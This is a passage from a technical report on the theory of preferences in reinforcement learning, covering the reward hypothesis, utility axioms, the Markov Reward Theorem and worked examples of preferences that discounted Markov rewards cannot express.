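# Preferences as Expected Reward in Reinforcement Learning, and the Desires This Leaves Out

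## How reinforcement learning describes a preference

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Acting well means collecting as much reward as possible over time. Computer scientists use this scheme to give machines goals, and cognitive scientists use it to model how people and animals pursue theirs.

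Reinforcement learning contains a fairly strict theory of preference, in which preferring one course of action to another means expecting a larger sum of rewards from it. Many preferences fit this theory, but others fit it badly or not at all, such as a refusal to trade safety for any amount of money. Whether wanting something has much to do with reward is a separate question.

### A small decision problem

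A robot looks after a tree that bears a single fruit. The fruit is unripe now, will be half-ripe after one step and ripe after two, and then stays ripe. At each step the robot can pick the fruit or wait. Once it picks the fruit, nothing further happens.

The ripeness of the fruit is the *state*, the description of the situation on which the robot's next choice and reward depend. Picking and waiting are the *actions*. A sequence such as "unripe, wait, half-ripe, wait, ripe, pick" is a *history*. A *policy* is a rule for what the robot does in each state, such as "wait until the fruit is ripe, then pick it". It may leave some choices to chance. The *reward function* assigns a reward to each step. Suppose picking the fruit earns 3 if it is unripe, 4 if half-ripe and 5 if ripe, and waiting earns 0. Each of these is a *Markov reward*, the standard kind in the field, because it depends only on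 the latest step.

Rewards that arrive at different times need a common measure. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The *return* of a history is the sum of its rewards after this shrinking:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t. The *value* of a policy π is the return to expect from following it:

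$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives these definitions and ranks policies by value, highest first.

Now compare the 3 for picking at once with the 5 for picking two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05, so waiting is better. With 0.7 it is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 5 = 2.45, and the robot should pick the unripe fruit. The full ranking looks like this:

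| Policy | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at once | 3 | 3 |
| Pick when half-ripe | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Pick when ripe | 4.05 | 2.45 |
| Never pick | 0 | 0 |

The rewards are the same in both columns, but the order of the first three policies reverses. For discount factors between 0.75 and 0.8, the half-ripe fruit ranks first. So ranking policies requires both a reward function and a discount factor. The policy with the highest value is the *optimal* one, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as the policy with the largest average discounted return from the starting state.

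The word "expected" matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a bird has a one-in-five chance of taking the fruit during each wait. At a discount factor of 0.9, the policy of waiting for ripe fruit has a value of 0.8 × 0.8 × 4.05, or about 2.59, so picking at once has the higher value. In this problem, adding the bird has exactly the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.72.

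Some researchers do not discount future rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) expresses a person's preferences over policies through the long-run average reward per step, which suits tasks that go on forever. By that measure, all four policies for the fruit tree tie at zero, because a single reward, however large, adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps.

### The reward hypothesis, and the claim that reward is enough

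In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, generalized this scheme by proposing the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose "can be well thought of" as maximizing a single quantity, the total reward the agent can expect to receive (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). Whether this is true depends heavily on what "well thought of" means, and researchers took two decades to work out what would make the hypothesis true or false.

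Meanwhile, researchers went on using the reward hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) compare it to the Church–Turing thesis about what computers can compute, as a commitment that researchers adopt before the science begins. They credit it with much of the field's success, but object that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts five conditions on preferences, usually without noticing.

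In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed something that sounds similar, that reward is enough for intelligence. In their view, all the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation, serve the single end of helping an agent collect as much reward as it can from its environment. One example is a squirrel, whose reward might be survival time or freedom from pain. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes this view in order to dispute it.

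Sutton's hypothesis is that a sum of rewards can stand for any goal, while the 2021 claim is that the pursuit of reward in a rich enough world accounts for abilities. One could accept either and reject the other. The pursuit of reward might account for everything a squirrel can do even if some human purposes are not sums of rewards. Or every purpose might be such a sum, while the abilities that serve it have some other explanation. Sutton's hypothesis does not by itself imply that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence. Bowling and colleagues show that this conclusion follows if one adds John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

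### Reward, utility, preference and desire

Writers on these claims often do not distinguish between four different things. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), for example, starts from the premise that rewards "encode tasks, goals, or desires". Grouping them is not a problem in a paper about tasks, but the differences matter for what follows.

A *reward* belongs to a single step. The robot gets 5 at the moment it picks the ripe fruit.

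A *utility function* assigns a number, called a *utility*, to each whole outcome, here a history, so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility. Waiting for the ripe fruit brings rewards of 0, 0 and 5, which give that history a utility of 4.05 at a discount factor of 0.9. A coin toss between picking at once and waiting for the ripe fruit has an expected utility halfway between 3 and 4.05, or 3.525. The robot should turn it down, because half-ripe fruit gives a utility of 3.6 for certain. A ranking of the fruits alone would not be enough to make this choice. The return is a special kind of utility because it is the sum of numbers assigned to the steps in a history, and utilities in general need not be such sums.

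A *preference relation* specifies which of two options is at least as good as the other, without assigning a number to either. Two options may be equally good, which is different from having no ranking between them. Bowling and colleagues formalise a goal as a preference relation on probability distributions over histories. They deliberately define it without reference to the environment, which then limits which histories are possible. In their account, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, the distribution of histories it produces is always at least as good.

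A *desire* is the ordinary mental state of wanting something to be the case. It does not require a comparison between options, and it need not affect behaviour. The owner of the tree may long for a warm autumn but do nothing about it, because the weather is out of their control. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes goals, which control behaviour, from desires, which may not affect it.

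The four can also belong to different parties. Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who receives and learns from the rewards she devises. The preference is Alice's, and the formulas don't determine whether Bob ends up wanting what she wants or wanting the reward.

### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho argue in a September 2026 paper that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. In their account, rewards are the smallest pieces of a notation, values are compound expressions built from them, and the meaning of the whole is a ranking of policies.

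Their argument starts from a classical result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a utility function represents a preference, so does any function made by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant. Two utility functions can therefore assign very different numbers to the same state of affairs and still agree on every choice, so the particular number has no significance apart from the ranking. Abel and Ho hold that the same is true of rewards. They add that rewards do not give a ranking until someone decides how to combine them, as the two columns for the fruit tree showed.

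The tree also shows how far two notations can differ and still mean the same. Here is a second reward function beside the original:

| Step | Original reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick unripe fruit | 3 | 3 |
| Pick half-ripe fruit | 4 | 3 |
| Pick ripe fruit | 5 | 3 |
| Wait while unripe | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait while half-ripe | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wait while ripe | 0 | −0.2 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward function gives the same values as the original, although the second column alone would suggest that its designer valued waiting and did not care how ripe the fruit was when picked. Waiting for ripe fruit is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.05, as before; the half-ripe fruit is worth 3.6 and never picking is worth 0. The match depends on the discount factor. At 0.7, half-ripe fruit is exactly as good as unripe under the second reward function, but not under the original.

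The second column uses *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to the next state s′. The potentials here are 0 for unripe, 1 for half-ripe, 2 for ripe and 0 for a bare tree. Along any history the added terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and adds the goal of beating yesterday's time. Unless the runner also counts each slower time as a loss, the best plan under the new goals is to slow down and then improve, over and over.

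Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, for a fixed environment and discount factor, if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes. These are potential shaping, multiplying by a positive constant, and shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

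Abel and Ho offer their reading as one way of looking at goals, and it works well for that purpose. It replaces the vague question of what reward can capture with the definite question of which rankings of policies some reward function produces. The drawback is that two agents who rank all policies alike then have the same goal, even if they differ in what else they hope for. That seems acceptable for goals, but much less obviously so for desires.

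### Two senses of "expressing" a preference

Abel and Ho are not quite consistent about what a reward function means. They define its meaning as a ranking of policies, but then say that potential shaping preserves meaning because it preserves the *optimal* behaviour. Shaping preserves both, so the difference doesn't matter in that case, but it matters a great deal in general. Reward functions that rank all policies alike must agree on the best one, as Skalse and Abate point out, but reward functions that agree on the best policy can still rank all the others differently.

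A reward function can express a preference in a weak sense, where the preferred policy is optimal, or in a strong sense, where expected reward ranks all policies in order of preference. In this report, "express" has the strong sense unless otherwise stated.

The weak sense is easy to satisfy for any fixed deterministic policy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance. Skalse and colleagues give a reward of 0 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does anything else. The chosen policy then has a value of 0, and any policy that makes the agent act differently has a negative value. However, Abel, Dabney and colleagues note that no reward can make one policy strictly better than another from the start if the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. For example, a robot that picks the fruit at once never uses its plan for ripe fruit, so changing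 that plan doesn't change the reward it receives.

This recipe is less useful than it looks, because the designer has to know the right policy beforehand. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour for much the same reason, since intelligence is then needed for little except carrying out the policy. The recipe also doesn't ensure that the other policies are ranked correctly. For the policy "wait until the fruit is ripe, then pick it", with a discount factor of 0.9, it gives picking half-ripe fruit a value of −0.9, picking unripe fruit −1, and never picking −8.1. An owner who would rather the fruit were never picked than picked early gets the right optimal policy but the wrong order for the rest. This matters in practice because learning often stops short of the optimal policy, and the ranking of the other policies then determines which failures count as improvements.

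That owner has a remedy, which is to make early picking cost something and leave waiting at 0. Sometimes no remedy exists. Skalse and colleagues work through a problem with two states, which one can picture as rooms A and B. The agent starts in either with equal chance and at each step stays or crosses over, and the discount factor is 0.5. Write a for the reward for staying in A, b for leaving A, c for leaving B and d for staying in B. The four deterministic policies then have these values:

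| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Settle in A | 1.5a + 0.5c |
| Settle in B | 1.5d + 0.5b |
| Stay put | a + d |
| Keep switching | b + c |

Four policies have 24 possible orders without ties. Skalse and colleagues fix which of the two settling policies is worse, which leaves twelve, and find that reward functions can produce only six of them. In the table, the first two values always add up to one and a half times the third plus half the fourth, whatever a, b, c and d are. The average value of the settling policies is therefore always a weighted average of the other two values, with weights of three quarters and one quarter. Someone might prefer both staying put and keeping on the move to heading for a favourite room. That ranking is definite, but no reward function can produce it, because both of the last two values would have to exceed both of the first two, and the averages could not then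 be equal. A different discount factor changes the weights to (1 + γ)/2 and (1 − γ)/2, but the contradiction remains.

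## When preferences can be written as a reward

The two-room problem shows that some rankings of policies lie beyond any Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences over histories instead, and find the exact condition under which a Markov reward can express them. As an argument for the reward hypothesis, their result runs as follows:

1. A goal is a preference relation over gambles whose outcomes are histories.
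2. That relation satisfies four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
3. It also satisfies a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, which governs how a preference between two futures changes when the same step comes before both.
4. Therefore some Markov reward, with a suitable discount factor for each kind of step, expresses the goal.

The inference is a theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

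### Goals as preferences over histories

A *step* is an observation together with the action the agent then takes, and a history is a finite sequence of steps. A *gamble* assigns a probability to each of several histories. In a given environment, a policy produces one gamble over histories of one step, another over histories of two steps, and so on.

A policy can run forever, but each of these histories stops. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare the gambles only from some length onwards, so early leads don't count. In the fruit-tree problem without discounting, picking at once has the highest total after one step, with 3, and picking half-ripe fruit has the highest after two steps, with 4. From the third step on, waiting for ripe fruit has the highest total, with 5, so it ranks first. All these policies tie at zero on average reward per step. In general, the total of a policy with a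 higher average eventually becomes higher and stays higher, so eventual preference agrees with the average where the averages differ and can often break ties.

However, some policies can't be ranked this way. Suppose one policy earns 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on without discounting, and another always earns 0. The first policy's running total alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so neither policy is at least as good as the other from any point onwards. The ranking of policies is therefore incomplete, even though the ranking of histories is complete. Abel and Ho call eventual preference a natural view but "just one choice".

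Another choice is to assign a utility directly to each infinite history, without using rewards, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) do in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it.

### Four axioms for gambles

A ≿ B means "A is at least as good as B", and A ∼ B means "A and B are equally good". The gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise is written pA + (1 − p)C. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Here we consider someone who likes them in that order.

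*Completeness* means that the person can rank any two gambles:

$$A \succsim B \ \text{ or } \ B \succsim A$$

For preferences to be written as a reward, a person offered an apple or a banana must prefer one or be equally happy with either. They cannot find the two impossible to compare, which is a real restriction if the options are, say, justice and mercy.

*Transitivity* rules out going round in circles:

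$$\text{if } A \succsim B \text{ and } B \succsim C, \text{ then } A \succsim C$$

Someone who preferred the apple to the banana, the banana to the chocolate and the chocolate to the apple would pay a little for each swap to the item they preferred, and after three swaps would have the item they started with and less money.

*Independence* means that mixing the same third option into two gambles leaves their order unchanged. For any p strictly between 0 and 1:

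$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$$

Suppose one coin yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, while a second coin with the same weighting yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers the apple to the banana should prefer to toss the first coin. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. The choice makes no difference if it shows tails, and if it shows heads, the first coin gives the apple, which they prefer. This argument is persuasive for someone who cares only about what they end up with, but less so if they also care about the spread of possible results.

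*Continuity* means that every option between two others has a break-even point:

$$\text{if } A \succsim B \succsim C, \text{ then } pA + (1-p)C \sim B \text{ for some } p \in [0,1]$$

Suppose a person prefers a guaranteed apple to a banana, and the banana to guaranteed chocolate. Then some chance of the apple, perhaps 70%, with chocolate otherwise, is exactly as good to them as the banana, unless they would refuse any risk of chocolate for the sake of the apple.

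### From the axioms to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies these four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents it, in the sense that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i)$$

A utility function of this kind guarantees the axioms. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, which gives completeness, and ordering numbers by size never produces a cycle, which gives transitivity. Mixing in the same C adds the same amount to both averages, which gives independence. As p rises from 0 to 1, the average moves smoothly from u(C) to u(A), so it passes through u(B), which lies between them. This gives continuity.

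For the other direction, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build the utilities from break-even points. If the apple has utility 1 and the chocolate 0, the banana's utility is its break-even chance, 0.7. A fair coin toss between apple and chocolate is then better than a gamble that gives the banana 60% of the time and chocolate otherwise. By independence, one can replace the banana with an equally good gamble, a 70% chance of the apple, which makes the whole gamble as good as a 42% chance of the apple, compared with 50% for the coin toss. Every gamble on the three foods reduces in the same way to a single chance of the apple, and that chance is its expected utility. There are infinitely many histories, and there may be no best or worst one, but one can assign the utilities 1 and 0 to any two that differ in rank.

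### A reward that depends on the whole history

A utility for every history is already enough to produce rewards. Write h·t for the history h followed by the step t, and reward each step by the utility it adds:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Suppose a traveller gives a utility of 0 to staying at home, 4 to a day in Rome, 3 to a day in Naples, and 10 to Rome followed by Naples. If each day's reward is the utility it adds, the reward for Naples is 3 on its own but 10 − 4 = 6 after Rome. The rewards for the longer trip then sum to 4 + 6 = 10, which is the trip's utility. The same holds for any history, because each step's reward adds a utility that the next step's reward subtracts. The sum is therefore the utility of the full history minus that of the empty history, which can be set to zero.

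So the first four axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on everything that has happened. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) state in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that, for histories of a fixed maximum length, the four axioms hold if and only if the expected sum of some history-dependent reward expresses the preference.

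Bowling and colleagues call this version of the hypothesis trivial, which seems right, since the rewards just divide each history's utility among its steps. They also require remembering the whole history, which a limited agent, or a limited person giving the rewards, may not be able to do. With ten kinds of step there are 10²⁰ histories of length twenty, each with its own utility, and an agent could hardly use what it learned in one to act well in another. A Markov reward for the same problem consists of ten numbers, one for each kind of step. The interesting question is therefore which further condition makes the reward Markov.

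### Why one discount factor is too few

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a condition and found that the usual formula, with one discount factor for every step, is too narrow. His example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities to some of the possible walks:

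| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| From the middle path, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, stay one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump to the middle and then to the low path at once | 70 |
| From the high path, stay one step, then jump twice | 60 |

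These preferences do not look irrational, but discounted rewards cannot reproduce them. Suppose the reward for staying on the high path for a step is x, and the discount factor is γ. Waiting one step before jumping is worth 60, so x + 70γ = 60. Similarly, the reward y for staying on the middle path satisfies y + 80γ = 70. With γ = 0.9, x is −3 and y is −2, so staying on the high path forever is worth −30 and staying on the middle path forever is worth −20, which reverses the original preference. The same reversal occurs for every discount factor below 1, because y − x = 10 − 10γ is always positive.

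The utilities do fit if each kind of step has its own discount factor:

| Step | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying on the high path forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying for one step before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required.

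Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, slightly restated. Another makes the agent indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour, and another makes the distant future matter less and less. The most important addition is *dynamic consistency*, which requires that if the agent prefers one plan to another for what follows an action, it still prefers that plan after taking the action. The agent's utility functions for these plans before and after the action therefore represent the same preferences over gambles, so they can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. The constant is the reward for the action, and the multiple is its discount factor.

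This derivation does not require the multiple to be below 1. Suppose the walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and staying carries a "discount" factor of 1.2. If a walker who slips then jumps to the low path, which is worth 80, the utility U of trying to stay satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The rewards would grow without limit if the walker never slipped, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

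Pitis also shows that a single discount factor is enough to express a preference in the weak sense. For any discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function assigns the correct utilities to the best policy and to each first departure from it. In the cliff example with a factor of 0.9, that function includes the rewards −3 and −2 above. It correctly ranks getting down to the low path as soon as possible highest, but it wrongly ranks staying on the middle path forever above staying on the high path forever. An agent that doesn't reach the best policy could therefore make itself worse off while its value went up.

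Pitis ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, whereas Bowling and colleagues rank histories. He does so because a history does not show the dangers that the agent risked but escaped. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets no one, the history contains no accident, and it is unclear whether to judge it by the result or by the driving. Ranking gambles over histories deals with part of this problem, since a policy of overtaking on blind bends leads to some histories with crashes.

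### Ignoring the past when comparing futures

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh returned to histories and simplified the conditions. They add to the first four axioms a single requirement, *memorylessness*: the order of two futures does not depend on what came before them. If t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h, the utility then takes the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$$

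where m(t) is a positive multiplier. Instead of a number for each history, the preference needs just two numbers for each kind of step. The traveller fits this pattern: Rome has a reward of 4 and doubles the worth of what follows, so Rome and then Naples is worth 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

This is still more general than a plain sum of rewards. Suppose a rich starter is worth 1 and a plain one 0, while an excellent main course is worth 10 and a decent one 9. The rich starter spoils the appetite and multiplies the worth of whatever follows by 0.1. The diner prefers the excellent main course after either starter, so memorylessness holds. But the rich starter with the excellent main course is worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while the plain starter with the decent one is worth 9. Under a plain sum, the first dinner would be worth 11 and rank above the second, because both its courses are better.

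A stronger axiom, *additivity*, excludes such cases. It requires preferences to stay the same when the opening of a history changes, even if that opening occurs on only one branch of a gamble. Every multiplier must then equal 1, and the utility is the sum of the rewards, so one can improve each part of a history separately. Under a still stronger axiom, the utility depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. That suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance.

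Someone can satisfy the four classical axioms and compare futures without regard to the past, and still have a goal that can't be expressed without multipliers as well as rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take this as evidence against a literal reading of the reward hypothesis.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues wanted one axiom to cover plain sums, discounted sums and tasks that end. They start from the fact that a ranking of gambles can show how *much* better one option is than another. If A beats B by the same amount as C beats D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so a fair coin toss between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C. A biased coin can likewise express that one difference is 0.9 times another.

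Temporal γ-indifference uses this device to say what a step does to the futures that come after it. For every step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the gap between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the gap between A and B. Without any utilities, this becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

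Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film, and t is an hour in a queue. If γ(t) is 1, the coin is fair. The first gamble is a toss between queueing for the concert and going straight into the film, and the second is a toss between queueing for the film and going straight into the concert. The axiom makes the two equally good, because both give a half chance of queueing and a half chance of the concert. If γ(t) is 0.9, the person would rather not have the queue before the concert. The weights compensate by making the chance of the concert after a queue 53% in the first gamble and the chance of the concert without one 47% in the second, so the two gambles are still equally good.

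A check with numbers is easy. Let step a have a reward of 1 and step b a reward of 0, with a discount factor of 0.9 for both. Then u(a) = 1 and u(b) = 0. Doing a first gives u(ab) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, while doing b first gives u(ba) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Repeating a step gives u(aa) = 1.9 and u(bb) = 0. The weights are 1/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, and the two sides of the axiom come out as follows:

| Step placed in front | Left side | Right side |
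|---|---|---|
| a, with A = b and B = a | (u(ab) + 0.9 u(a))/1.9 = 1.9/1.9 = 1 | (u(aa) + 0.9 u(b))/1.9 = 1.9/1.9 = 1 |
| b, with A = a and B = b | (u(ba) + 0.9 u(b))/1.9 = 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47 | (u(bb) + 0.9 u(a))/1.9 = 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47 |

A fair coin would have failed the first test, because the left side would have been 1 and the right side 0.95. We can therefore infer a person's discount factor from the coin bias at which they become indifferent.

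The axiom forbids a step that reverses the order of preference between the futures that follow it. Bowling and colleagues mention the familiar case of someone who prefers 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days, but after 100 days would rather have 100 dollars immediately than 110 dollars a day later. If both preferences belong to a single ranking of histories, waiting a hundred days reverses the order, which no discount factor between 0 and 1 can do.

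The fifth axiom is close to the conditions of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Given the first four axioms, it is equivalent to additivity if every γ(t) is 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues state the second equivalence for any γ(t) from 0 upwards, but their proof covers only positive numbers, and the equivalence fails when zero is allowed. If γ(t) is 0, all futures after t are equally good, whereas memorylessness would preserve the differences between them. Allowing zero is useful because this framework uses it to mark the end of a task.

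### The Markov Reward Theorem

Write ε for the empty history, in which nothing has happened. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u that represents it through expected utility, a reward r(t) for each step and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step, such that u(ε) = 0 and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

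The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this rule repeatedly gives a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of the steps before it.

The proof is short. Suppose the five axioms hold. The first four provide a utility function, and adding a constant sets u(ε) to zero. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the step on its own. Now apply the fifth axiom with the history h as A and the empty history as B. Since equally good gambles have equal expected utility, multiplying through by 1 + γ(t) gives

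$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The second term is zero and u(t) is r(t), so this is the rule.

Conversely, suppose the rule holds. The first four axioms follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Averaging the rule over the histories in a gamble A shows that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t). The right-hand side doesn't depend on A, so the left-hand side is the same for any other gamble B. Hence u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A), and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the fifth axiom.

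The preference determines the discount factors, so the designer does not choose them separately. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent compares total rewards. If it is a constant below 1, the agent compares standard discounted returns. The upper limit of 1 is less well justified. The proof works equally well for larger values, and the limit excludes the preferences of the traveller for whom Rome doubles the pleasure of Naples and of Pitis's walker, who has a factor of 1.2.

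The theorem also fixes the rewards, apart from their scale, because it concerns a richer preference that ranks histories of every length. The two reward functions in the fruit tree example give the same value to every policy that runs forever, but they differ on histories that stop early. Under the original rewards, a single step of waiting beside unripe fruit has a utility of 0, the same as the empty history. Under the second reward function, that step has a utility of 0.9, which makes it better than the empty history.

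Because there are so few numbers to find, Bowling and colleagues can give a procedure for finding them. It uses comparisons among single steps and steps done twice to locate their break-even points, then sets r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For step a, this gives γ(a) = 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. For step b, the formula divides zero by zero, so b has to be put before a step with nonzero utility, such as a, which gives γ(b) = u(ba)/u(a) = 0.9. The work grows with the number of kinds of step, which is far smaller than the number of histories.

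### What the theorem asks of a goal

The theorem shows that a Markov reward expresses someone's goal if that goal is a preference over gambles on histories and satisfies the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues present their work as specifying what the hypothesis requires, and they don't judge whether anyone's goals meet those requirements. Abel and colleagues add that preferences are only one language for describing goals, so the assumption that a goal is a preference can also be challenged.

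Human behaviour gives little reason to think that people's preferences meet the conditions for being written as a reward, though it does not refute the claim that preferences meeting those conditions can be written that way. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which found little empirical support for discounted sums as a model of human choice. Pitis replies that people often fail to act rationally on the goals they have, as do Bowling and colleagues. This is a good answer when someone regrets a choice and calls it a mistake, but a poor one when they understand the axiom, see that their preference violates it, and keep the preference.

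A violation may not matter in a particular environment, though. The "only if" half of the theorem covers preferences over all gambles on histories, including many that the environment never produces. Someone may have incoherent preferences about situations that can't arise, and a Markov reward may still rank the available policies exactly as they would.

It is also somewhat debatable what counts as a sum of rewards. Sutton's hypothesis uses a single number received at each step, whereas the theorem uses a reward and a discount factor. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a designer can discount the rewards before giving them to the agent, which then only has to add them up. But the agent would then receive 1 for step a at the start and 0.9 for the same step after b, so the numbers it receives would depend on its past. A running product of the discount factors is enough to track that dependence.

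An agent can still have a best way to act when its goal fails the axioms. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that for histories of limited length, an optimal policy exists if preferences are complete, transitive and *consistent*. Consistency is half of independence, and requires that if A is at least as good as B, mixing the same C into both never makes the first gamble worse than the second. The result does not require continuity, but it can fail without consistency. In their two-step counterexample, the agent, judging from the start, wants to perform a certain action as rarely as possible, but after a particular first step, the same preferences favour that action. Any plan that is best from the start is no longer best after that step, so no policy is optimal at every stage.

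## Preferences about patterns and the order of events

A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, so it seems badly suited to wants about how steps fit together. Many ordinary wants are of this kind. If a manager wants two nurses, Ada and Ben, to each work one of the two shifts every day, whether Ben should work the late shift depends on who worked the early one. Handing a friend twenty euros keeps a promise if the friend lent you the money, and is a gift otherwise. Someone who wants coffee before work gets little from passing the coffee machine on the way home.

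### One of each

Write a for a shift that Ada works and b for one that Ben works. The days ab and ba are good, and aa and bb are bad. Suppose a Markov reward expressed this preference. By the rule in the Markov Reward Theorem, ab would then have a utility of r(a) + γ(a)u(b), and aa a utility of r(a) + γ(a)u(a). These differ only in the last term, and the same goes for ba and bb. Writing ≻ for "is better than", we get

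$$ab \succ aa \;\Rightarrow\; u(b) > u(a), \qquad ba \succ bb \;\Rightarrow\; u(a) > u(b)$$

Both can't be true, so no such reward exists. As Bowling and colleagues point out, this kind of preference violates the fifth axiom.

Giving the early and late shifts separate rewards doesn't help. Write E for the reward for an early shift and L for a late one:

| Day | Return |
|---|---|
| Ada early, Ben late | E(Ada) + γL(Ben) |
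| Ben early, Ada late | E(Ben) + γL(Ada) |
| Ada works both | E(Ada) + γL(Ada) |
| Ben works both | E(Ben) + γL(Ben) |

The rewards for the two fair days always add up to the same total as the rewards for the two unfair ones, so the fair days can't both have a higher reward than both unfair days. Abel and colleagues use a problem of this form in the main proof of their 2021 paper. They add that the problem stays unsolvable under any other discount factor or rule for how actions lead from one state to the next.

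### Three definitions of a task

Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward, and they defined "task" in three ways. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. It may be a ranking of policies, which can leave some pairs unranked. Or it may be a ranking of histories of a fixed length, such as preferring to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

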